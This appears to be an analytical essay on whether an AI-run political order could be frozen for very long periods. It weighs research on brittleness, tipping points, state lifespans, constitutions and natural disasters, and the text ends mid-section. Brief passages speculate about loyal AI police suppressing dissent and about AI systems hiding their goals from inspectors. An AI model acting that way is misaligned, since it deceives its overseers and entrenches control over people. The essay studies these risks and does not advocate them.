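George Orwell argued in 1945 that expensive, complicated weapons favour despotism, whereas cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance. The history of gunpowder partly supports this. Costly forts and artillery strengthened central governments against barons and small cities, but some of those governments shared power with parliaments. More generally, a technology tends to strengthen central control when it requires large sums, scarce materials or a network that someone can switch off, and to weaken it when people can make, copy and hide the technology themselves.

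Many technologies can both strengthen and weaken a government's control. The most capable AI models need huge data centres, which a government can find and regulate, but once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can copy it. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found that protests start less often in autocracies where more people use the internet, but that the internet helps a protest to continue once it has begun. Whether the internet helps a ruler therefore depends partly on how well he can prevent protests from starting.

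Control of a technology can also change hands. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) studied government-controlled radio in Germany. Before 1933 its broadcasts favoured the republic, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places that could receive them. Within weeks of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, broadcasts from the same transmitters were winning him votes. The republic's officials had correctly judged how useful radio could be to a government, but had not planned for a different government controlling it.

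Computers in the 1960s filled rooms and belonged mainly to governments, universities and large companies, so critics reasonably feared them as tools of bureaucracy. Twenty years later, prices had fallen enough that people were buying computers for their homes.

The effects of a new technology are hardest to plan for when they take the longest to appear. A church official who inspected Gutenberg's workshop in the 1450s would have seen a faster way to produce indulgences. Luther's protest came more than sixty years later. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest cities in Europe had a press, and many universities that wanted books were outside the Church's control. Rubin doubts that the Church could have suppressed printing even if it had wanted to.

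## What makes an order brittle

By 1500 the Catholic Church had outlasted rival popes, hostile emperors and several popular heresies, but that record was a poor guide to how it would cope with cheap pamphlets. An institution that withstands threats it has faced before can still be vulnerable to others. Ecologists, engineers, economists and archaeologists have proposed several explanations for this. Some depend on human weaknesses that an order run by machines might not share.

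### Resistance, robustness, resilience and brittleness

*Resistance* is how little a system changes during a disturbance. *Robustness* is the ability to keep doing a particular job across a particular range of disturbances, so judging a claim of robustness requires knowing both the job and the range. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) distinguishes two meanings of *resilience*. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance. Ecological resilience, the meaning used here, is how large a disturbance a system can take before it shifts to a different state. A system is *brittle* if it holds firm against ordinary disturbances but fails suddenly and widely beyond some limit.

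An earth dam hardly moves under an ordinary flood, so its resistance is high. It is robust against any flood its spillway can carry, and the reservoir may return to its usual level within days. But the dam is brittle, because water pouring over the top can wash it away in hours.

A pine forest is almost the opposite. A fire can kill most of the trees, and the forest may need a century to recover, so its resistance and speed of return are both low. But if seedlings come up after every fire, it remains a forest, and its ecological resilience is high.

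A dictatorship whose police clear every protest within an hour has high resistance and returns to normal quickly, but neither fact shows how large a protest would have to be before the police refused their orders. The founders of a frozen order would also find it hard to tell how close they were to such a limit, even though they could see every day how calm the streets were.

### How steady control can weaken a system

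Holling argues that managers who hold one thing steady often make the rest of the system more fragile. In eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze the dry grasslands in short, intense bursts, which kept a balance between fast-growing grasses and deep-rooted ones that could survive drought. Ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, and the fast-growing grasses crowded out the deep-rooted ones. The land produced more until a drought came, and then woody shrubs could take over permanently.

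In the 1950s and 1960s, forest managers in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers of their needles. The spraying kept trees alive, and companies built more pulp mills to use them. But the spraying also left moderate numbers of budworm feeding over ever larger areas, which exposed the forest to a worse outbreak than any before. Agency staff in New Brunswick thought they had the insect under control and plenty of wood, but a forest inventory in the late 1970s showed there would not be enough for the existing mills. Holling calls this combination of lost resilience and tighter control over information and action "brittleness".

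Holling fits such cases into a general pattern, the *adaptive cycle*. A system grows quickly, then spends a long time accumulating resources while its parts become tightly connected. A disturbance releases the accumulated resources, and what survives reorganises, sometimes into something new. In *Panarchy* (2002), he and Lance Gunderson also described a *rigidity trap*, in which a system has enough resources and control to stifle renewal and so stays in the long accumulation phase. Such a trap can last a very long time, as the founders of a frozen order would want. The cycle is hard to test because its phases have no fixed length. A state that has been stable for 300 years might be about to enter the release phase or have centuries left.

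The argument about steady control holds only if variation keeps the protective parts of a system in place and managers do not replace those parts. Holling himself raises the best counterexample, which is that birds and mammals have flourished while holding their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them. He found that they can survive a range of about 20°C in body temperature, compared with about 30°C for cold-blooded animals in water and 40°C for those on land. He concluded that steadier regulation inevitably reduces resilience in whatever it regulates, which is a lot to infer from three groups of animals that differ in many other ways.

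Birds and mammals can tolerate this loss because five different mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to burning more energy, control their temperature over overlapping ranges. They use about ten times as much metabolic energy as cold-blooded animals to do this. Tight control therefore need not end in collapse, but doing it safely takes a lot of resources. New Brunswick did not collapse either, and its crisis led to a new law on forest management, which Holling thinks put the province on a better path.

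### Putting out every small fire

A hypothetical forest shows how successful control can lead to disaster later. Suppose a valley contains 20 equal blocks of trees in a row, and each gains 1 tonne of dead wood per hectare a year. Lightning starts one fire a year, in the block with the most fuel, and a fire can spread only into blocks with at least 15 tonnes per hectare. If the blocks burn in an order that always keeps the neighbouring blocks below that threshold, each fire burns one block and stops. Each block then burns every 20 years, when it holds 20 tonnes per hectare.

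A new fire service then puts out 98 per cent of fires on the day they start. After 15 years every block holds at least 15 tonnes, so nothing in the valley can stop a fire that escapes. The service still has about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) of going 30 years without an escape. If a fire then escapes, it will burn all 20 blocks, with an average of 39.5 tonnes per hectare. That is as much fuel as about 40 ordinary fires would burn, and the heat may kill old trees that had survived the smaller fires.

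Burning one block on purpose every year would solve the problem, though it would create some smoke and destroy some timber. If better crews put out 99 per cent of fires instead, fires would escape half as often, but the problem would remain because more fuel would usually build up before each escape.

The example simplifies real forests. Dead wood rots, so fuel does not build up forever, and some cold mountain forests burned rarely but severely long before anyone fought fires. The example more closely matches the dry pine forests of the western United States, where frequent small fires once cleared the ground. The political analogy also requires grievances to pile up like dead wood. Unpaid debts may do so, but other grievances fade as people forget them or move away, and a protest that the government tolerates may encourage the next one instead of using up the anger behind it.

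### Protection against the wrong shock

Even a forester who allows small fires can prepare for the wrong ones. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle used a computer model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer knows where sparks are likely and leaves gaps between the trees to save as much timber as possible on average. In the resulting forests, more than 90 per cent of the squares still held a living tree after an average spark.

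The designer gets this result by putting firebreaks where sparks are common and leaving large unbroken patches where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best arrangement mathematically. On a flat surface,

area of the best patch ∝ (likelihood of a spark there)^(−2/3)

In a forest designed for an uneven pattern of sparks, a district where sparks are a thousand times rarer should have patches of trees a hundred times larger. If the pattern changes, those patches will burn. Carlson and Doyle found that when sparks fell evenly on such a forest, large fires became more common than small ones. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Similarly, a state that has had famine only in the south and builds nearly all its granaries there is vulnerable to famine in the north.

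Carlson and Doyle see similar fragility in computer networks, which can cope with the loss of a router but not with certain bugs in their software. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that complexity arises mainly to make systems robust but can then create new fragility.

Newman and colleagues objected that a sensible designer would not aim only for the best average. They gave extra weight to large losses and tested the result on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with more, while the chance of losing the whole forest disappeared. So in this model a designer can avoid the worst foreseeable disasters by giving up very little average yield. Newman and colleagues also expected smaller patches to limit the damage from mistakes and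 unexpected sparks, but they did not test this, and they warned that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

The model also describes real forests poorly, as Carlson and Doyle acknowledge. In its mathematical version, fires above a given size become a thousand times rarer when that size increases a hundredfold, but in the records that Newman and colleagues cite, they become only about ten times rarer.

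### Why old institutions become costly and hard to change

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and public works, all of which cost something to maintain. They usually choose the most rewarding additions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same cost. A kingdom's first canal might feed a thousand families and its tenth only fifty, but the kingdom must maintain all ten. Eventually so much of its income goes on upkeep that it can't afford to recover from a shock it would once have survived, and some of its people may be better off without the kingdom.

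Tainter's theory assumes that new problems keep arriving and that societies rarely cut back. Tainter accepted that a new source of energy can support further complexity. He later described how the Byzantine Empire survived the loss of its richest provinces in the seventh century by making its army and administration simpler and cheaper. The theory is difficult to test because nobody can easily measure the total benefit of a bureaucracy.

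In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that organised groups defend old industries and slow the adoption of new methods. Suppose a tariff gives ten sugar producers 1 million each and costs 20 million consumers 1 each. The country loses 10 million, but the producers have a strong reason to organise, and no consumer will spend a day fighting over a loss of 1. Olson argued that such groups take time to form and seldom disband, so they accumulate in countries with long periods of stability. War can destroy them, and he used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945.

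Both countries also had more rebuilding and catching up to do. Stability does not necessarily produce narrow groups. Olson himself pointed out that a union representing most of a country's workers would bear much of any damage it did to the economy, so it would have reason to be moderate.

An institution can become rigid even without selfish groups, according to the economist Robin Hanson. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he gives the example of software. As programmers add features, separate parts of a program come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder because it may break something elsewhere. Streamlining helps for a while, but owners almost always end up replacing large programs with ones written from scratch. He thinks that laws, firms and empires age in a similar way, and that a world government might too. It would have less outside competition, so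 its officials would be freer to fight over benefits and entrench themselves.

Interdependence can grow much faster than the number of rules. If any of 100 rules may affect any other, a reformer has 4,950 pairs to check. Sorting the rules into ten groups of ten that affect each other only as whole groups cuts the number to 495. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot, but he does not answer. His argument relies on analogies, and some of his own examples count against it. Older firms grow more slowly, but they seem no more likely to die in a given year than younger ones, and life on Earth as a whole keeps producing innovations.

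### Hidden discontent

A government may also misjudge its own strength because its subjects lie to it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this *preference falsification*. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by considering the discomfort of lying and the rewards and punishments, which depend on how many others support each side. Those who most dislike the government will oppose it when few others do, while others wait until opposing it looks safer.

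Each person therefore has a threshold, which Granovetter (1978) defined for a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before they joined too. In a crowd of 100 people, one might protest alone, another once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. The first protester sets off the second, and soon all 100 are protesting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody joins the first protester. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so even a good survey might not show which one was about to revolt.

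This would explain why revolutions surprise even people with strong reasons to watch for them. In September 1977 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress it. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed a general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement".

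Kuran's theory is hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a regime's fall to hidden opponents and its survival to the lack of a spark. The model also treats private opinions as fixed, but some Iranians may have turned against the Shah only during 1978, because of what his soldiers did. Still, Kuran identifies a real weakness of harsh rule, because a government learns less from public praise the more it punishes criticism.

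### Tipping points and slow recovery

Kuran's crowd is one example of a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a small further push causes a large change that may be hard to reverse. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, use a simple equation to show how this works. With one choice of numbers, it becomes

rate of change of x = x − x³ − P

Here x is public support for a regime, on a scale where about 1 means strong support and about −1 strong opposition, and P is pressure on the regime, from food shortages for example. The first term makes existing support or opposition self-reinforcing, and the second stops either from growing without limit. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) suggest three forces that stabilise a real society in this way: elites who benefit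 from the existing order, reluctance to abandon things people have invested a lot in, and the pull of majority opinion.

| Pressure P | Support x when settled | Sudden loss of support needed to tip the regime | Recovery time after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

As pressure rises from 0 to 0.38, support (x) falls by just over a third, but the regime's resilience falls by almost nine-tenths. At a pressure of about 0.385, the supportive state disappears and x drops to about −1.15. Removing the pressure would then raise x only to −1. To restore support, the government would need a push in its favour as strong as the pressure that brought it down.

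The last column shows *critical slowing down*. Near the settled state, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1, and the recovery time is 1 divided by that rate. The rate reaches zero at the tipping point, where the forces that restore support no longer outweigh those that erode it. Slow recovery is a sign of lost resilience, and observers can look for it without knowing where the threshold is. When disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, each month's support resembles the previous month's more closely and the swings become wider. Scheffer and colleagues looked for these signs in centuries of tree-felling records.

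Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that a system can tip without its recovery slowing first if it is hit by one huge shock or a run of random disturbances, or if conditions change too fast for it to follow. A noisier environment can produce false alarms, and some systems recover faster as they approach the threshold. Reliable estimates also need long records, usually at least 30 to 50 observations for each period. The title of one study, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, suggests that the method can be of limited use outside a model. A government that breaks up every protest makes slow recovery harder to detect, because the streets will return to normal quickly even if support for the government recovers slowly.

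### Which causes would remain if AI ran the order

Olson's argument depends heavily on human limits. Lobbies form because people want things for themselves and find it easier to organise in small groups. AI officials that all shared one goal would have nothing to lobby for, although the people who owned or instructed them might still lobby.

Kuran's mechanism works only if people hide their opinions and can hurt the rulers by defecting. Rulers with loyal AI soldiers and police would have less to fear from defection, and closer surveillance might reveal discontent earlier. The same weakness could return if AI systems hid their goals from the people inspecting them.

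The complacency at New Brunswick's forest agency was partly a human failing, and an AI monitoring every stand of trees might have noticed the wood shortage years earlier. But the African grasslands would have lost their deep-rooted grasses under any manager, human or AI, who kept the herd steady and valued only this year's yield.

AI could reduce the problems that Tainter and Hanson describe without removing their causes. It might make administration far cheaper and untangle an old legal code in days. But returns would still decline, because an AI would also do the most useful things first. An AI-run order would also consist largely of software, which is Hanson's clearest example of rot.

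Carlson and Doyle's model applies no matter who places the firebreaks. A later paper on the theory, *Complexity and robustness* (2002), presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems. A more capable designer who cared only about the average result might leave even less margin. One told to avoid very large losses could give up a little output for much more safety, at least against shocks it could foresee.

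Tipping points also arise from feedback within a system, whoever runs it. An AI that knew where a threshold lay could avoid it by reducing the pressure. But if the pressure came from a rule the founders had frozen, the AI would have to break the rule or look for another way to reduce the pressure.

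## Evidence on whether old and rigid orders fail more often

If interest groups, tangled rules and hidden discontent build up over time, old states should fall more often than young ones. If rigidity brings states down, orders that cannot change their rules should fall more often than equally old orders that can. These predictions are separate because a state can be both old and flexible. Researchers have tested the first on hundreds of premodern states. The best evidence on the second comes from written constitutions, and ancient villages in the American Southwest provide a little evidence on both.

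### How long premodern states lasted

Doctors and engineers use *survival analysis* to study when patients die or machines fail. They calculate the risk at each age, counting only those that have reached it. For states, the risk at age 100 is the share of century-old states that end within the next year.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 324 premodern states from the MOROS database and 291 from the Seshat database. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) had found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. But that study covered only 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

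An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how the risk of failure changes as states age. Suppose 10,000 states begin at the same time. In the first case, the risk is always 0.5 per cent a year. In the second, it rises steadily from zero to 0.8 per cent a year over 200 years and then stays there. In the third, it never stops rising.

| Yearly risk of ending | Left after 50 years | After 200 years | After 400 years | After 1,000 years |
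|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7,790 | 3,680 | 1,350 | 67 |
| Rises, then levels off | 9,510 | 4,490 | 910 | 7 |
| Keeps rising | 9,510 | 4,490 | 410 | 0 |

People resemble a more extreme version of the third case. Their risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. States resemble the second case, so a few can last a very long time. The levelling therefore counts against the idea that every state has a maximum age. Even so, an order would need an average risk as low as about 1 in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

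The levelling also does not show that states stop decaying. Weitz and Fraser (2001), in *Explaining mortality rate plateaus*, showed how a population of organisms can reach a steady death rate while its members go on weakening. The same could happen to states if each has a reserve of strength that fluctuates randomly but tends to shrink, and fails when that reserve runs out. Few states would fail at first, while their reserves are still full. Failures would then become more common, but the unlucky states would drop out, leaving mostly those whose reserves happened to hold up. The group's overall risk would therefore level off even though every reserve still tends to shrink.

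*Theories and Models* describes Nassim Taleb's view that human projects age in reverse, so the longer one has lasted, the longer it should continue to last. The same pattern could arise because fragile states fail sooner, leaving mostly sturdy ones. If 100 sturdy states have a yearly failure risk of 0.2 per cent and 100 fragile ones have a risk of 1 per cent, about 67 sturdy and 13 fragile states will remain after 200 years. The average risk will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.33 per cent without any state becoming safer. The premodern records show no such fall in the first two centuries.

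### Doubts about the ageing of states

The rise in risk may come partly from gaps in the records. A state that lasted fifteen years might leave no ruins, or historians might call it a rebellion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that Seshat mostly sampled at 100-year intervals, so researchers could easily miss a state that began and ended between two samples. A state that lasted 40 years had only a 40 per cent chance of existing at the turn of a century.

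Wand tested a model in which the risk of ending never changes but short-lived states are less likely to enter the data:

number recorded at lifespan t ∝ e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the constant risk of ending, and b controls how quickly a state becomes likely to leave a record. This model fitted the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model, and the Seshat data slightly less well. Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing result, but both explanations fit the data, and only better records of short-lived states could decide between them.

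The agreement between the databases is also weaker support than it seems. They are not independent, because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS (Kemp, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, 2024). Kemp, who co-wrote the 2023 study, also says that historians define the end of a state loosely. An ending in MOROS may be a complete collapse, a coup that replaced one dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) reports that the pattern held when the researchers left out dynasties, and that they used both early and late estimates for disputed dates.

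This mixture is a serious flaw in a study of collapse, but it matters less to founders of a frozen order who would also count a coup as failure.

The study measured age, not rigidity. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few could all weaken a state over two centuries, but they did not test which of these did. Tim Lenton, a co-author, said in the university's announcement that some past societies survived crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". That would imply that a frozen order is less likely to last, but it is his reading of history and does not follow from the survival curves.

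Experience of government may even make reform easier. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* argues that the United States had more success rebuilding Japan and Germany after 1945 than building new states because both countries had a long history of statehood. Both had just lost their regimes, but their long-established bureaucracies and habits of government survived and helped them rebuild.

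### Timber and trouble in the Pueblo villages

Between 500 and 1300, Pueblo farmers in what is now the southwestern United States went through five transformations, in which they abandoned old settlements and changed their buildings, pottery and rituals. They built with timber, and the outermost ring of a well-preserved beam shows the year the tree was cut. Archaeologists have dated enough beams to count the trees cut each year over eight centuries.

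Scheffer and colleagues used these yearly counts of trees cut in their 2021 study to look for the slow recovery that can precede a tipping point. They could not measure how the villagers felt about their way of life, so they assumed that unrest and insecurity would disturb building. They looked mainly for rising *autocorrelation*, the resemblance between one year's count and the previous year's.

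The researchers removed the long-term trend in building, then calculated the autocorrelation within a window, usually 60 years long, moved forward a year at a time. The autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. To check whether this could be luck, they made 1,000 randomised versions of each record and estimated that chance would produce such a set of rises about 4 times in 1,000 (P = 0.0038). The swings in building also grew wider.

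Drought alone does not explain the transformations. Tree-ring estimates of how much of the region could grow maize each year show that every period included bad spells that did not end it. The first two periods ended in poor years, but farmers had come through worse ones earlier. The third began to break down before the great drought of the mid-1100s. This fits a slow loss of resilience better than a simple effect of drought.

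The largest transformation was the exception. In the late 1200s, every remaining farmer left the Four Corners area, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The signs beforehand were erratic, and the climate worsened severely around the time they left. The researchers attribute the transformation to outside causes, but this period was so short that they had to use a 20-year window, which makes any trend harder to see. Slow recovery might therefore have given decades of warning before the smaller changes but no warning before this one.

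The study has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the date of each breakdown by looking at the graph, and they examined only periods they knew had ended in one. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that selecting only records that end in collapse can produce false warning signs, because a system that collapsed by chance may look as though it had been losing resilience. A stronger test would include long periods without a breakdown, to see whether autocorrelation rose in those too.

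The researchers considered a direct role for rigidity but found little support for it. Rising autocorrelation might mean that villagers were repeating what they had done the year before, whatever the weather, but then the swings in building should not have grown wider, as they did. In most periods, building also seemed to follow the maize harvest more closely as time went on, though only one of these links was statistically significant. Michelle Hegmon and colleagues found more support in 2008, when they compared three societies in the region and concluded that the more rigid ones went through harsher transformations, though three societies are too few to settle the matter.

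### Mesa Verde and Zuni

Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, compared two Pueblo regions that faced drought in the same centuries. Within about forty years, the people of Zuni moved from scattered clusters of small buildings into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms. Their descendants still live in the region. At Mesa Verde, people built towers and defensive walls, and archaeologists have found direct evidence of violence. By 1300 the whole population, probably more than 25,000 people, was gone.

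Settlements became more varied in size in both regions before the change. The variation was greater at Mesa Verde, but no one could have predicted from its rise alone which region was about to empty. The regions differed more clearly in their public buildings. In the mid-1200s, village plazas became much more varied in size at Mesa Verde, while those at Zuni stayed similar. The researchers take the change at Mesa Verde as a sign that religious groups were splitting into factions.

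Zuni also gave up its exclusive ritual buildings. Between 1225 and 1275, about half the public buildings in each region were open to only a few people. In the next period, none of Zuni's 27 public buildings were exclusive, while 8 of Mesa Verde's 18 still were. Spielmann and colleagues conclude that inclusive institutions helped Zuni manage the change. However, Zuni's count covers 1275 to 1325, when people were already moving into towns, so the open plazas may have resulted from the successful move rather than caused it. Zuni was also luckier with farmland, because the warmer, drier climate opened new fields in its uplands, while the amount of good land per person fell at Mesa Verde.

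### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions allow a more direct test of rigidity, because each one includes rules for changing it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions adopted around the world since 1789 and estimated that half would be replaced or suspended within about 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had coincidentally proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years, because most of the adults alive at its adoption would by then be dead.

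Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions generally lasted longer if they were easier to amend, if many groups had taken part in making them, and if they were more detailed. Ease of amendment helps because people who can change a rule when conditions change have less reason to throw out the whole document. In a 2012 study of Latin America, Gabriel Negretto similarly found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution when politicians could not adapt it through amendments or court rulings.

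Cause and effect could also run the other way. Rival parties that trust one another may agree to an easy amendment procedure, and the constitution may last because of the trust rather than the procedure. A general who plans to abolish a constitution has no reason to amend it first. Procedures are also hard to compare, so the estimates of ease of amendment relied partly on how often countries with similar procedures had amended their texts. In a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton cast doubt on how much the procedures matter. They found that a country's habit of amending, measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted new amendments better than the formal rules did.

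A rigid constitution can last if somebody has the authority to reinterpret it. The US Constitution is one of the hardest to amend and the oldest national constitution still in force. Americans have amended it only 27 times, but judges have repeatedly changed what it means in practice. In the 1930s, for example, the federal government gained broad powers over the economy without an amendment.

A constitution can also outlast the political order it was written for. In 1989 Hungarian legislators rewrote most of their 1949 communist constitution to create a multiparty democracy. Legally this was an amendment, and the document stayed in force until the end of 2011. If flexibility does help constitutions last, it does so by letting people change their contents, so it doesn't help founders who want those contents to stay fixed.

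### The Church, Venice and the emperors of Japan

Some institutions have lasted far longer than any written constitution. Three of the most famous kept some things fixed for centuries while changing others.

| Institution | What stayed fixed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | Its core creed and its government by bishops, with the pope at their head | Its territory, the language of worship and its teaching on religious freedom |
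| Venice, 1297–1797 | Rule by a hereditary nobility under an elected doge | Its main source of wealth, its security councils and sometimes the list of noble families |
| Japanese monarchy | The ruling family | The emperor's power, legal position and claim to divinity |

The Church ruled much of central Italy until 1870, and its leaders thought their independence depended on ruling it. When the Church lost the territory, it kept its authority over Catholics elsewhere. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom. Catholics still disagree about whether the council reversed a teaching or developed it. An institution that can describe a change as a development has some of the freedom judges have when they interpret an old constitution.

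Venice came closest to freezing its ruling class. In 1297 it began to restrict its Great Council to families already represented there. The nobility opened twice under the pressure of war, admitting about thirty new families in 1381 after a dangerous war with Genoa and selling noble status from 1646 to pay for a war with the Ottomans. The closed nobility lasted five hundred years, until the council voted to dissolve itself in 1797 with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon. Critics blame the closed elite for Venice's decline, but Napoleon also defeated larger states with very different governments.

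The Japanese imperial family has held the throne since at least the sixth century. For most of the time between 1192 and 1868, military rulers governed in the emperor's name, so anyone who wanted power had to defeat them and could leave the emperor in place. The monarchy survived by giving up almost everything except the succession. Its greatest danger today comes from fairly recent limits on who can inherit. Eight women reigned in earlier centuries, but a law of 1889 limited the throne to men, and a law of 1947 excluded sons born outside marriage. Prince Hisahito, born in 2006, is the only male heir of his generation.

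These institutions are famous because they survived, so they cannot show how often others like them failed. Kemp left both the Papal States and the Venetian Empire out of MOROS, which excludes cases with doubtful statehood or very uncertain dates. These institutions do show that a fixed feature can last for centuries if people can change enough around it. They also suggest that a family or a creed is easier to preserve than a territory or a set of policies.

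### From human-run states to AI-run ones

The lifespans of premodern states are a poor guide to how long an order run by AGI would last, because those states had foreign enemies, ageing rulers and soldiers who could change sides. MOROS does not yet record why each state ended, so nobody can use it to test whether older states would still have been at greater risk without conquests and succession disputes. An AGI-run order might avoid the rise in risk if it came mainly from quarrels among heirs, but might not if it came from exhausted soil or growing complexity.

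Scheffer argues in a University of Exeter statement that modern societies should not expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones, since scarcity and perceived unfairness can still cause discontent and violence. This argument is reasonable for societies that people run, but less so for an order whose loyal AI police could contain the discontent.

The same problem affects the evidence on constitutions. A badly adapted constitution fails because people find it no longer suits them, cannot amend it, and have the power to replace it. AI enforcement could take away that power without making the rules suit anyone better. A rigid AI-run order might then last despite the link between rigidity and short life that Elkins and his co-authors found, leaving its subjects under rules that people in the past would have replaced.

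## The argument that an AI-run order could absorb natural shocks

Loyal AI police might stop people from overthrowing an order that no longer suited them, but they could do nothing to stop a volcano. The case that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make in *AGI and Lock-in* for surviving such disasters has five premises:

1. An institution can keep its information, its AI systems and everything else it needs to recover in many places, so no local disaster can destroy it.
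2. Disasters that could reach every site at once are rare.
3. Most of these would do their damage by blocking sunlight for a few years, and machines can run on nuclear power or stored energy in the meantime.
4. Disease does not affect machines.
5. An order that settles other solar systems can outlive Earth.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their argument "solid", and they are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill spends one sentence on the claim that environmental risks could be managed, mentioning disease, floods and droughts. He thinks it reasonably likely that someone will gain lasting control of the future, but he is not confident of it. Floods and droughts can topple governments but rarely threaten a species, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are mainly concerned with disasters that might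 end civilisation.

### The odds of lasting a million years

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century. He counts both human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so if the risk never changed,

chance of surviving a million years = (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

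Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because most of this risk comes from hazards that would kill people but not machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord puts the risk per century at 1 in 10,000 each for supervolcanic eruptions and natural pandemics, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. These add up to about 2 in 10,000, though he means them only as rough orders of magnitude. If machines were unaffected by disease and could survive the darkness after an eruption, almost all of this risk would disappear.

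| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Chance of lasting 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Ord's total for natural risks) | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (his figure for asteroids and comets) | 99% | 90% |

Even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would do most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere, according to Finnveden and colleagues. A much larger one could melt the Earth's surface, but such objects are far rarer. Finnveden and colleagues also expect future technology to detect and deflect asteroids very effectively. Astronomers think they have already found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and about 95 per cent of the roughly 920 that are between 1 and 10 kilometres.

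Deflection is much less advanced. Ord told 80,000 Hours he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed methods would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity's survival. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, so it is a thousand times harder to push off course. Comets more than 10 kilometres across are about as likely to hit Earth as asteroids of that size, but they often travel faster and are harder to spot. An order that stopped developing technology too early might never be able to deflect asteroids or comets this large.

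Humanity's long survival gives some support to the low estimate of natural risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

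But this is only an upper limit on the risk. If the risk were just below 1 in 87,000 a year, a civilisation would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a million years. The better odds in the table therefore depend on Ord's estimates for each hazard, which he describes as partly subjective.

Humanity's record of surviving natural shocks also provides little evidence about how machines would fare. Solar storms do not harm people on the ground, so our ancestors would have survived any number of them, but they can damage electrical systems. A storm in March 1989 cut off electricity across Quebec for about nine hours, and a stronger one in 1859 disrupted telegraphs in several countries. An AI-run order could protect its power grids and store spare transformers, but it would first have to recognise which natural events threatened machines more than people.

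### Why more copies may not help

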